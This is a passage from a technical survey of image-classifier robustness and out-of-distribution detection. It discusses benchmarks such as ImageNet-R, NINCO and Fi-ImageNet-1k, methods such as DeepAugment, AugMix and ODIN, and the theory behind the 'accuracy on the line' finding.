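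The paper's summary claim that synthetic robustness is "at most weakly predictive" of natural robustness is a little too strong for its data. In an appendix, the correlations between average corruption robustness and the four video tests range from 0.50 to 0.65, although those for ObjectNet and ImageNet-A are close to zero.

### How Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-R

Hendrycks and colleagues objected that existing natural test sets changed several things at once, such as the camera, the place and the year, so it was hard to tell why a method had failed. They also thought there were too few such sets to support general conclusions.

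The largest of their new test sets for ImageNet classifiers was ImageNet-R, short for ImageNet-Renditions. It has 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, cartoons, toys, sculptures, tattoos and embroidery. ImageNet's makers had told their annotators to accept only photographs, so renditions are rare in the training data. People recognise scenes in line drawings as quickly and accurately as in photographs.

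Hendrycks and colleagues found most of ImageNet-R's images on Flickr with searches such as "lighthouse cartoon". Mechanical Turk workers picked out the ones that showed the class, and graduate students then removed images with wrong labels or objects from more than one class. The set also includes line drawings from an earlier dataset, without its mirrored duplicates and completely black images. As with ImageNet-A, the researchers chose classes that are hard to confuse with each other. They also needed classes with plenty of renditions, such as strawberries rather than radiators.

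The checks weren't perfect. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) lists ImageNet-R among several test sets in which at least 5% of the images are of the wrong kind, which for ImageNet-R means ordinary natural images.

### Blurry photographs, shopfronts and clothes

The other three datasets cover different kinds of natural shift.

| Dataset | Contents | What changes |
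|---|---|---|
| Real Blurry Images | 1,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes | Sharpness |
| StreetView StoreFronts | Shopfronts of 20 kinds of business, from Google Street View | Country, year or camera |
| DeepFashion Remixed | Photographs of 13 kinds of clothing | Size, viewpoint, zoom, or how much of the garment is hidden |

Real Blurry Images is a direct check on ImageNet-C's computer-generated blurs. Hendrycks and colleagues collected the images by searching Flickr for the names of ImageNet classes with the word "blurry" added.

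The shopfront and clothing datasets come with their own training sets, and each test set changes one attribute at a time. The 200,000 shopfront training pictures were all taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019 with a new camera system. The French test pictures were taken in the same year with the same system, so if a network does worse on them, the researchers can rule out an older camera as the cause.

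### DeepAugment

Hendrycks and colleagues also introduced a form of data augmentation called DeepAugment. Earlier methods mostly altered the pixels directly, for example by rotating a picture or adding noise. DeepAugment instead passes the picture through a damaged neural network:

1. Take a network that turns one image into another. The researchers used one that compresses and rebuilds pictures and one that increases their resolution.
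2. Damage it at random, for example by setting some of its weights to zero or reversing their signs. Distort the signals between its layers as well.
3. Run the training pictures through it and save the results, changing the damage from time to time. The objects stay recognisable, but their colours, textures and edges change in unusual ways.
4. Train the classifier on the original and distorted pictures together, with the same labels.

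The researchers did not tune the distortions carefully. They also tried untrained networks with random weights, which worked about as well (57.6% error on ImageNet-R, against 57.8%). This suggests that the method depends on the variety of the distortions, not on anything the image-to-image networks had learned.

On ImageNet-C, DeepAugment lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 60.4. Adding AugMix lowered it to 53.6.

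### Which methods helped on natural shifts

The table gives error rates on ImageNet-R and on ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes.

| Network and method | Ordinary pictures | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| with ImageNet-21K pretraining | 7.0% | 62.8% |
| with self-attention | 7.0% | 63.2% |
| with adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% |
| with speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% |
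| with stylised pictures | 8.9% | 58.5% |
| with AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
| with DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.8% | 58.7% |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as much labelled data as the usual training set, lowered the ImageNet-R error by only 1.1 points. Self-attention, which helps a network relate distant parts of a picture, helped even less. Combining DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error by 10.7 points without improving accuracy on ordinary pictures.

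The same combination also did best on Real Blurry Images, where it lowered ResNet-50's error from 58.7% to 51.7%. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C helped here too.

The error on shopfronts roughly doubled in France, rising from 27.2% to 56.7% with ordinary training, from 26.6% to 55.4% with AugMix and from 30.5% to 59.1% with DeepAugment. Changing the camera or year never added more than 1.4 percentage points. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that French buildings and shopfronts look noticeably different, while they could see no consistent sign of the camera or year. They tested only data augmentation on this dataset because they could keep each copy of the pictures for just 30 days.

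The clothing scores are mean average precision, for which higher is better. ResNet-50 scored 77.6 on ordinary test pictures and averaged 55.1 on the shifted ones. Pretraining gave the best shifted score, 58.3, but it raised both scores by 3.2 points, so the gap stayed at 22.5.

Hendrycks and colleagues sum up their results in a table like this one, which they call highly simplified. In it, "No" can mean either evidence against a benefit or a lack of evidence for one.

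| Method | ImageNet-C | Real Blurry Images | ImageNet-R | DeepFashion Remixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Self-attention | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Diverse data augmentation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pretraining | Yes | Yes | No | No |

None of the four methods helped in every column, which is evidence against treating robustness as a single property. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that researchers should test every method on several shifts, and should test ImageNet models on at least ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R.

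### How far the reply succeeds

Hendrycks and colleagues presented ImageNet-R as clear evidence against the hypothesis that robustness methods "cannot help with natural distribution shifts". They had two good counterexamples, and one is enough to refute that hypothesis. But the full paper by Taori and colleagues claims only that current methods are often, though not always, ineffective on natural shifts, which is compatible with the counterexamples.

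Taori and colleagues confirmed the ImageNet-R result with their own measure, effective robustness. DeepAugment with AugMix gave ResNet-50 an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R, but they found no such benefit on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The combination raised ResNet-50's average accuracy on corrupted images from 41.6% to 58.3%, while its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 rose only from −0.8 to −0.1 points, which could be chance in a set of 10,000 images.

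They also compared corruption robustness with ImageNet-R robustness across many models and found a correlation of 0.35 overall, but 0.76 among models that used a robustness method other than adversarial training. In that group, which includes the data augmentation methods, ImageNet-C results predicted ImageNet-R results fairly well.

The evidence from blur is good but limited. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-C's synthetic blurs by 20 points, from 65% to 45%, but lowered it by only 7 points on the real blurry photographs, about a third as much. There were 1,000 of these photographs, so some of the smaller gains, such as 2 points for self-attention, depend on about 20 pictures.

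ImageNet-R is also an easier test for augmentation than the word "natural" suggests, because stylised training images imitate works of art and ImageNet-R contains paintings. Mintun and colleagues later found a closer overlap of this kind between augmentations and the ImageNet-C corruptions.

The shopfront and clothing results support Taori and colleagues. Hendrycks and colleagues say that no method improved performance on DeepFashion Remixed's shifted images much beyond what performance on ordinary images would explain. They therefore go too far in calling the gains on ImageNet-R and real blur a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks. ImageNet-C was a useful guide to natural shifts in sharpness, texture or other local details, but a poor guide to changes in country or in how a garment appeared in the picture.

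Later researchers have built larger tests of geographic shift. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) uses two collections of pictures of household objects, DollarStreet (38,000 pictures from 54 countries) and GeoDE (61,000 from six world regions). It argues that benchmarks such as ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C cannot capture the variety of real settings because they rely on artificial corruptions or criteria fixed in advance.

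### The texture-bias hypothesis

Hendrycks and colleagues also took their results as support for the texture-bias hypothesis, which Geirhos and colleagues had proposed in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). Geirhos and colleagues tested people and convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the family that includes AlexNet and ResNet, on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People saw a cat with elephant skin as a cat, but the networks classified it as an elephant.

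A network that relies on natural textures should do badly on embroidery and cartoons, and training that scrambles textures should help. Both predictions held on ImageNet-R. However, renditions also change outlines, colours and backgrounds, so the results do not establish texture as the cause.

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) found that networks can learn to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. The choice of data augmentation affected the bias much more than the network's design or training objective did. This fits the ImageNet-R results, where augmentation helped far more than self-attention.

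Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) challenge the original experiment in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. In the experiment's hybrid pictures, the texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave networks more evidence for texture than for shape. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture. When they cut the pictures into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces, the network kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. With a 3-by-3 grid, which leaves larger parts of the object intact, the network kept 83%. They conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the outlines of an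 object's parts.

Their smoothing filter removed only about half of the texture by their own measures, so the 80% figure probably understates how much the network uses texture, though it is still far above 28%. A modern training recipe raised that 28% to 62% for the same ResNet-50 design. Augmentation does improve results on ImageNet-R, but the gains may come as much from broader use of shape as from less reliance on texture.

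### Pretraining on renditions

Pretraining on ImageNet-21K seemed to help little on ImageNet-R, but pretraining on about a billion Instagram pictures cut a large ResNeXt-101's error from 57.5% to 24.2%. DeepAugment with AugMix cut the same architecture's error only to 47.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues say in their summary that their method beat models with 1,000 times more labelled data. This was true on ImageNet-C, where its mCE was 44.5 against 51.7, but not on ImageNet-R.

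They discounted the Instagram result because users post many drawings and other artworks there, so ImageNet-R may not have been a distribution shift for that model. Taori and colleagues raised the same concern. Neither group knew how many renditions the Instagram data contained.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues later ran a controlled version of this comparison with CLIP. They trained one model on 57 million natural images and another on 57 million images sampled at random from a web collection, an estimated 8% to 14% of which were renditions. The model trained only on natural images was right 17.8% of the time on test sets of renditions from which natural images had been removed, compared with 39.6% for the other model. It was slightly better on natural test images. This is strong evidence that much of CLIP's success on renditions comes from training on renditions, and it supports the caution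 of both groups in 2020.

### Accuracy on the line

The trend line was common but not universal. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on ordinary and shifted data across several tasks. The line explained 99.6% of the variation between models on ImageNetV2 and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of ordinary training data moved the model along the line but not off it.

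They offer a simple mathematical model of why this happens. Suppose there are two classes, each a round cloud of points, and a classifier separates them with a flat boundary. If the centre of a class lies z standard deviations from the boundary, the accuracy is Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now let the shift multiply the distance between the centres by α and the spread of the clouds by γ. The centre then lies αz/γ standard deviations from the boundary, which gives

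Φ⁻¹(acc₂) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(acc₁).

This is a straight line when both accuracies are on the Φ⁻¹ scale. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, for example, an ordinary accuracy of 90% corresponds to z = 1.28. The shift reduces z to 0.90, so shifted accuracy is about 82%. The shift may also move the centres in a random direction, but with many dimensions that direction is almost parallel to the boundary, so accuracy changes little.

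The argument assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to the classifier. If the training data contain information about the shift, a model can score above the line. This could reconcile the two sides of the 2020 dispute, because augmentations that change texture may give a network some information about renditions but give it little about French shopfronts.

In other cases, accuracy on familiar data only weakly predicts accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues tested models that look for tumours in tissue samples. Among models with 95% accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. For small pictures with Gaussian noise, a linear fit explained only 44% of the variation. When the researchers gave the noise the same statistical pattern as the pictures, this rose to 93%, as their theory predicts.

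Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that the relationship can reverse when the data are noisy and contain irrelevant features, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy have lower shifted accuracy. An engineer therefore needs evidence that the line holds for a particular shift before using ordinary accuracy to choose a model. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a partial solution. Where accuracies follow a line, the rates at which pairs of models agree tend to follow a similar one, and engineers can measure agreement without labels.

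Robustness to natural shifts does not guarantee robustness to synthetic ones either. In *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (2022), Feuer, Joshi and Hegde called a model robust if it kept at least 90% of its ordinary accuracy under a shift. A large version of CLIP kept 94% on natural shifts but only 68% on synthetic ones, and none of the models they tested reached 90% on synthetic shifts.

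## 2017–2026: Detectors built to beat the baseline, and flaws found in their tests

Hendrycks and Gimpel had invited other researchers to beat the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and many tried. By 2023 there were more than a hundred papers on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Most of the detectors in these papers leave the trained classifier unchanged and compute a different score from its logits or internal features.

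Many of these papers report a measure called FPR95. The tester sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ordinary images, then measures the share of OOD images it also accepts. Lower is better, and a detector that guesses at random would score 95%.

### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced ODIN, which modifies the MSP in two ways. It first divides every logit by a number T, called the temperature, before applying softmax:

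p_k(x; T) = exp(z_k/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + …).

With T = 1 this is the usual softmax. At a temperature of 1,000, the probabilities are almost equal, but inputs can change places in the ranking. For K classes, the top probability is then approximately

(1/K) × (1 + (z_max − z̄)/T),

where z_max is the highest logit and z̄ is the average of all the logits. ODIN therefore ranks inputs by how far the top logit stands above the average, while the MSP depends mostly on its lead over the nearest rivals.

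ODIN also changes the image slightly before scoring it:

x̃ = x + ε sign(∇ₓ log p_max(x; T)).

This moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the top probability. It reverses the fast method for making adversarial examples, which lowers the probability of the right answer. Liang and colleagues found that the change tends to raise the scores of ordinary images more than those of OOD images, which separates the two groups further.

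In ODIN's headline test, a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 had to reject cropped Tiny ImageNet images. FPR95 fell from 34.7% with the MSP to 4.3% with ODIN. AUROC rose only from 95.3% to 99.1%, because the MSP already ranked most pairs correctly. Other gains were smaller. For a Wide ResNet on the same images, FPR95 fell from 38.9% to 23.4%.

Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's T and ε separately for each OOD dataset, using 1,000 of its images to compare 210 combinations. Someone deploying a classifier has no such sample of the unfamiliar images it will receive. Liang and colleagues reported that the choice of tuning images seemed unimportant, but ODIN performed much worse in a later comparison that used separate classes for tuning and testing.

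### Outlier Exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) changed the training instead, in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. Their classifier learns from labelled images as usual, but it also sees images from some other dataset, for which it should spread its probability evenly over the known classes. Training minimises

average of −log p_y(x) + α × average of −(1/K)(log p₁(x′) + … + log p_K(x′)).

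The first average is over ordinary images x with correct labels y, and the second is over the outliers x′. The number α sets the weight of the second average. With three classes, an outlier given probabilities of 96%, 2% and 2% has a loss of 2.62, while one given equal probabilities has a loss of 1.10, the lowest possible. After training, the user can apply the MSP as before.

Outlier Exposure can make a classifier less robust. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Li, Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without Outlier Exposure. With it, detection of new classes improved on most test sets, but accuracy on shifted images of the known classes fell by more than 10%. A classifier that has learned to be unsure about many kinds of unfamiliar images may also become unsure about a known object in an unusual setting, such as a bus in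 the snow.

### Maximum logit and energy

Softmax discards the overall size of the logits, and two popular detectors restore it. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed the maximum logit in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*. The score is simply

z_max = max_k z_k.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) proposed the energy score in *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*. With the sign chosen so that higher means more normal, and with T = 1, it is

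S(x) = log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …).

Suppose a classifier knows cats, dogs and horses. One picture shows a cat beside a dog, and the other shows a chair.

| Picture | Logits | MSP | Top probability at T = 1,000 | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat beside a dog | 10, 9.5, 1 | 62% | 33.44% | 10 | 10.47 |
| Chair | 4, 1, 0 | 94% | 33.41% | 4 | 4.07 |

The MSP ranks the chair as the more normal picture because the classifier splits its probability between two good answers for the other one. The remaining scores rank the two pictures correctly. Similar cases could be common on ImageNet, where a classifier may split its probability among several breeds when shown a clear photograph of a terrier.

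The three scores are closely related. Taking the logarithm of the MSP gives log MSP = z_max − S, so

S = z_max − log MSP.

The energy score is the maximum logit plus a term that grows as the classifier becomes less confident. This term is zero when the classifier is fully confident and at most log K for K classes, or 6.9 for 1,000 classes. A picture of a horse with logits of 0, 0 and 10.2 has a higher maximum logit than the cat and dog but a lower energy score.

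This does not make the newer scores better in principle. If the picture with logits of 10, 9.5 and 1 had been the unfamiliar one, only the MSP would have flagged it. Large logits also don't reliably prevent pictures with several correct labels from being mistaken for OOD ones. When Li and colleagues used several logit-based scores to separate such ImageNet pictures from OOD ones, the AUROC was only about 60%.

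### OpenOOD

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) reviewed more than 100 papers and found no consistent choice of test data. Their OpenOOD project runs many detectors on the same data. The 2022 version mostly used small images. Version 1.5 added tests of nearly 40 methods and their combinations on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, as well as separate OOD images for tuning, from classes that do not appear in the test.

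OpenOOD divides the OOD data into "near" and "far". For CIFAR-10, the near sets contain pictures of other objects, and the far sets contain digits, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues sorted the sets by how well detectors performed on them, so the near scores are lower partly because of this sorting. The table gives AUROCs for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

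| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| ODIN | 82.9% | 88.0% | 74.8% | 89.5% |
| Maximum logit | 87.5% | 91.1% | 76.5% | 89.6% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| ReAct | 87.1% | 90.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

ReAct limits unusually large values among the network's internal features, and ASH removes most of the feature values and simplifies the rest. On ImageNet, ASH scored more than 10 points above the MSP on far data but only about 2 points above it on near data. On CIFAR-10, it scored about 12 points below the MSP on both. ODIN also scored below the MSP on CIFAR-10, the dataset used for its headline result.

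Outlier Exposure did best when the test data resembled its training outliers. It raised AUROC on near out-of-distribution data from 80% to 88% for CIFAR-100, where one of the two near test sets was similar to the outliers. With 200 ImageNet classes, it gained 1.5 points on near data and lost about 1 point on far data. Zhang and colleagues did not test it on all 1,000 classes because outliers that do not overlap with the test data are hard to find.

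Training the classifier better could improve detection more than using a better detection score. Training with AugMix, which Hendrycks and others had designed for robustness, raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 78.2% to 82.2%, the highest in the comparison.

OpenOOD also includes a test that combines detection with robustness. It adds pictures from ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNetV2 to the ordinary ones, and the detector should accept them all because they show known classes. The MSP's AUROC on near-OOD images fell from 76% to 61%, and most other detectors also lost more than 10 points. They were mistaking familiar objects in an unfamiliar style for unknown classes. However, the classifier labelled only 54% of this enlarged set correctly, so many of the false alarms may have usefully flagged images it got wrong.

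### Better classifiers and failure detection

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that classifiers more accurate on their known classes also tend to be better at spotting unknown ones. When they improved the classifier and used its maximum logit as the score, this simple detector matched or beat the best methods on several benchmarks. When they made the same improvements to the leading existing method, the two detectors performed similarly.

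Higher accuracy does not always come with better detection. In OpenOOD, two transformers with about 81% accuracy on ImageNet were not noticeably better at detection than a ResNet-50 with 76%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that detectors designed around ResNets do not suit transformers. ASH and ReAct performed much worse on the transformers.

Jaeger and colleagues found the MSP best overall at catching a classifier's mistakes when they compared methods by the error rate among the inputs the classifier still answers, averaged over every possible threshold for rejecting inputs. Suppose a detector ranks four inputs from most to least trusted, and only the third answer is wrong. The error rates after one, two, three and four answers are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 14.6%. If the wrong answer had ranked last, the average would have been 6.3%. The measure also rewards methods that make the classifier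 itself more accurate.

On all data except inputs from new classes, including wildlife photographs and tissue samples, the best or nearly best score was either the plain MSP or its average over 50 runs with parts of the network randomly switched off. The MSP did not keep this advantage on new classes. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, the MSP's average error was 28.9% on corrupted pictures, against 31.2% for the maximum logit. With Tiny ImageNet pictures as new classes, the MSP's average error was 32.1%, against 27.0% for the maximum logit.

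Jaeger and colleagues also found a numerical fault that makes the MSP perform worse. Computers usually store probabilities as 32-bit numbers, which round 0.99999999 to exactly 1, so very confident answers tie and can't be ranked. For a transformer on CIFAR-10, this rounding affected 82% of the test images. Storing the numbers in 64 bits raised the AUROC for spotting mistakes from 86% to 95%. The maximum logit and energy score don't use probabilities, so some of their published lead over the MSP on accurate networks may come from rounding.

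### Easy outliers and hidden ImageNet objects

Several of ODIN's tests were easier than they looked. Zhang and colleagues left out its resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and the scene dataset LSUN because resizing had left visible artefacts, which a detector could recognise regardless of what the pictures showed. They also found that most OOD datasets in the literature belonged in the far group, which may explain why progress on near data had been slower.

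A worse fault was that many pictures meant to be out-of-distribution contained ImageNet objects. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random pictures from each of the common test sets for ImageNet classifiers. The table shows some of their results, excluding unclear pictures.

| OOD test set | Pictures that contain an ImageNet class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
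| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Hendrycks and co-authors had created two of these sets, ImageNet-O and Species, and had published Species with the maximum logit detector. The largest group in Species is fungi, and "mushroom" is an ImageNet class. Other images had labels that seemed to fall outside ImageNet's classes but also showed objects from those classes, such as a photograph of a flying fox with oranges in the background.

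Out-of-distribution test pictures that contain ImageNet objects penalise good classifiers. In a picture of an empty desert road, a transformer recognised a pole at the roadside and gave it a high probability, which counted as a false positive. A ResNet-50 missed the pole and rejected the picture, which counted as correct. Even a perfect detector would score badly on Species, with an FPR95 of about 54% if it accepted 95% of the pictures with ImageNet objects. SSB-hard makes up half of OpenOOD's near-OOD average for ImageNet, so faulty labels partly explain the small gains on that average.

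To replace these sets, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), which has 5,879 pictures in 64 classes. They checked every picture themselves and removed any that were doubtful or showed even part of an ImageNet object. They also excluded whole classes that fit any wording of an ImageNet label. For example, the Sumatran orangutan fits the label's plain word "orangutan", even though the label's Latin name refers to a different species.

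They tested eleven detection methods on NINCO with many classifiers, and few consistently beat the MSP. The most reliable was a version of the Mahalanobis distance, which uses the features in the network's last hidden layer:

s(x) = −min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

h(x) is the list of feature values for the input, μ_c is the average of these lists for class c, and Σ describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. An input gets a low score if it is far from every class average. The relative version compares these distances with the distance to a single Gaussian distribution fitted to all the training data.

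The best combination, a transformer with the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, still accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, often misclassifying them as sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, misclassifying them as bagels. Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested simple artificial images, such as a plain black frame like one from a failed camera. With one type of convolutional network, the Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey image, while the MSP rejected them all but failed another of these tests.

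Later researchers used the cleaner data. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes both NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, another hand-checked set, which has 31,807 pictures in 637 classes.

### Whether detectors answer the right question

Li and colleagues argue that cleaner tests and better scores can't solve the underlying problem. A network trained to tell cars from trucks learns features that separate the two, but its training doesn't require it to learn what separates a dog from both. The MSP measures whether the network is unsure which known label to choose, and the Mahalanobis distance measures whether an input has unusual features, but neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution.

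In one experiment, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 54%. They also used labelled examples to train a linear classifier to separate the features of ImageNet pictures from those of ImageNet-OOD pictures. Even with the largest network they tried, its AUROC was below 95%. They call this error irreducible, which is true only for a linear classifier using that network's features.

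Another of Li and colleagues' examples is weaker. Logit-based scores did no better than chance on the "striped" pictures in Textures, and they interpret this as confident mistakes about out-of-distribution inputs. But Bitterwolf and colleagues had found that these pictures often show zebras, which are an ImageNet class.

Estimating how common each kind of input is in the training data isn't enough to identify foreign inputs either. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is foreign are proportional to p(x | foreign)/p(x | ordinary), so they also depend on what foreign inputs are like. Suppose ordinary inputs are numbers centred on 0 and foreign ones are centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Under a perfect model of the ordinary numbers, −2 and 2 are equally unusual, although foreign inputs are hardly ever near −2.

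Adding an "anything else" class helps only if its training examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs the network sees later. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It rejected bottles and cans but failed to reject hamsters and mice.

Their argument rules out a general guarantee for detectors of this kind, but many of these detectors still rank foreign inputs far better than chance. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that pretraining on many classes usually helps, presumably because it gives the network more features for telling inputs apart.

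### The MSP in 2026

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) found images in ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. A project to relabel the set's 50,000 images had left 2,597 without a clear ImageNet class. Annotators examined these using reverse image search and descriptions from GPT-5.4, and kept 655 that clearly showed something outside the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, which ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. Because the images all came through ImageNet's own collection process, a detector can't succeed by recognising a different source.

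They ran 21 detectors on eight classifiers. The table averages the results for five of the detectors over all eight classifiers.

| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 78% | 74% |
| Maximum logit | 74% | 74% |
| Energy | 73% | 73% |
| ASH | 92% | 60% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 70% | 80% |

Relative Mahalanobis++ rescales the features to a common length before measuring distances. It had a lower FPR95 than the MSP on all eight classifiers, so by 2026 at least one detector consistently beat the baseline on this kind of input. But it still accepted most of the out-of-distribution images. ASH, which had the best ImageNet results in OpenOOD, did much worse than the MSP, mainly because it failed on the newer networks.

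The MSP is therefore no longer the best choice for finding new classes that resemble known ones. It is better suited to catching a classifier's own mistakes, and it still did this well in Jaeger and colleagues' 2022 comparison. It also needs no stored training data and almost no extra computing time.

### Vision-language models and words for foreign things

Models such as CLIP, which learn from pictures and captions, can classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. Applying softmax to these similarities gives an MSP much as in an ordinary classifier. But such models can also compare the image with words outside the class list, which gives the probability somewhere else to go. A method called NegLabel uses the score

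s(x) = A / (A + B),

where A is the sum of exp(similarity/0.01) over the ImageNet class names, and B is the same sum over a list of other words. A picture that matches the other words better gets a low score.

The result depends heavily on the list. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared several, and the table gives the average FPR95 of eight vision-language models.

| Other words | Fi-ImageNet-1k | NINCO | iNaturalist plants |
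|---|---|---|---|
| None (MSP) | 79.7% | 60.9% | 41.8% |
| 5,000 WordNet terms unlike the ImageNet classes | 74.6% | 44.9% | 1.2% |
| About 19,600 close relatives of the ImageNet classes, suggested by GPT-5.4 | 58.6% | 50.4% | 40.4% |
| The correct names of the foreign objects | 13.8% | 5.3% | – |

The WordNet terms almost solved the plant test but helped little with the near misses in Fi-ImageNet-1k, where the close relatives worked much better. The last row isn't a usable detector, because nobody knows in advance which foreign objects will turn up. But it shows that the models can separate most of these pictures from ImageNet's classes when given the right words. This fits Li and colleagues' argument that a detector needs some information about what the foreign inputs are like.

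## 2019–2026: How the scores rose and what the benchmarks still measure

Detectors of unfamiliar images improved slowly, but scores on the robustness tests rose fast. When ImageNet-A came out in 2019, a ResNet-50 classified about 2% of its images correctly. Within a year, another network classified 84% correctly. That network's mean Corruption Error (mCE) on ImageNet-C was 28.3, compared with 76.7 for the ResNet-50.

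Some of the gains came from better training methods. Others came from letting a network adjust during the test, or from training it on so many pictures that the test images may no longer have been unusual. A higher score is evidence of robustness to new conditions only if those conditions were new to the network.

### AugMix

Networks trained on altered pictures tend to memorise the particular alterations. Applying many random alterations in a row adds variety, but the picture soon becomes unrecognisable. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, avoided this by averaging several mildly altered copies:

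1. Draw three chains of random operations, such as rotating the picture, shifting it or reducing its number of colours. Each chain has one to three operations.
2. Apply each chain to the original picture, then average the three results with random weights that add up to one.
3. Average this mixture with the original picture, again with a random weight.

Suppose a pixel has the value 100 in the original and 120, 60 and 90 after the three chains. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the mixture has the value 96. If the original then gets a weight of 0.6 and the mixture 0.4, the final value is 98.4.

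AugMix left out changes in contrast and brightness, which are ImageNet-C corruptions, and used no noise or blur. This precaution doesn't rule out every overlap with the test, but AugMix held up fairly well when Mintun and colleagues later checked it.

AugMix also changes what the network learns to do. For each training picture x with the correct label y, the network classifies the original and two mixed copies, which gives three sets of probabilities, p, p′ and p″. Training minimises

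−log p_y(x) + λ × JS(p, p′, p″).

The number λ sets the weight of the second term, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the three sets disagree. If M is their average, then

JS = (KL(p‖M) + KL(p′‖M) + KL(p″‖M)) / 3, where KL(p‖M) = Σ_k p_k log(p_k / M_k).

Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the first a probability of 90% for the original picture, 90% for one copy and 60% for the other. The average is 80%, and the divergence is about 0.06. The divergence would be zero if all three answers were the same, so training discourages the network from changing its answer when only the picture's style changes.

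Hendrycks and colleagues tested the parts separately with a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-C, the small-picture version of ImageNet-C.

| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.9% |
| Random alterations | 17.0% |
| Random alterations and the consistency term | 14.7% |
| Random alterations with mixing | 13.1% |
| Mixing and the consistency term (AugMix) | 11.2% |

Random alterations alone account for nearly two-thirds of the improvement. Mixing helps more than the consistency term, and the two together do best.

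AugMix lowered the mCE of the researchers' own ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C from 80.6 to 68.4, and its flip rate on ImageNet-P from 57.2 to 37.4. It also lowered the error on clean pictures from 23.9% to 22.4%, whereas training on stylised pictures raised it to 27.2%. On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix reduced the typical gap between confidence and accuracy from 23.0 to 8.5 percentage points, averaged over four networks.

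### Adapting to the test pictures

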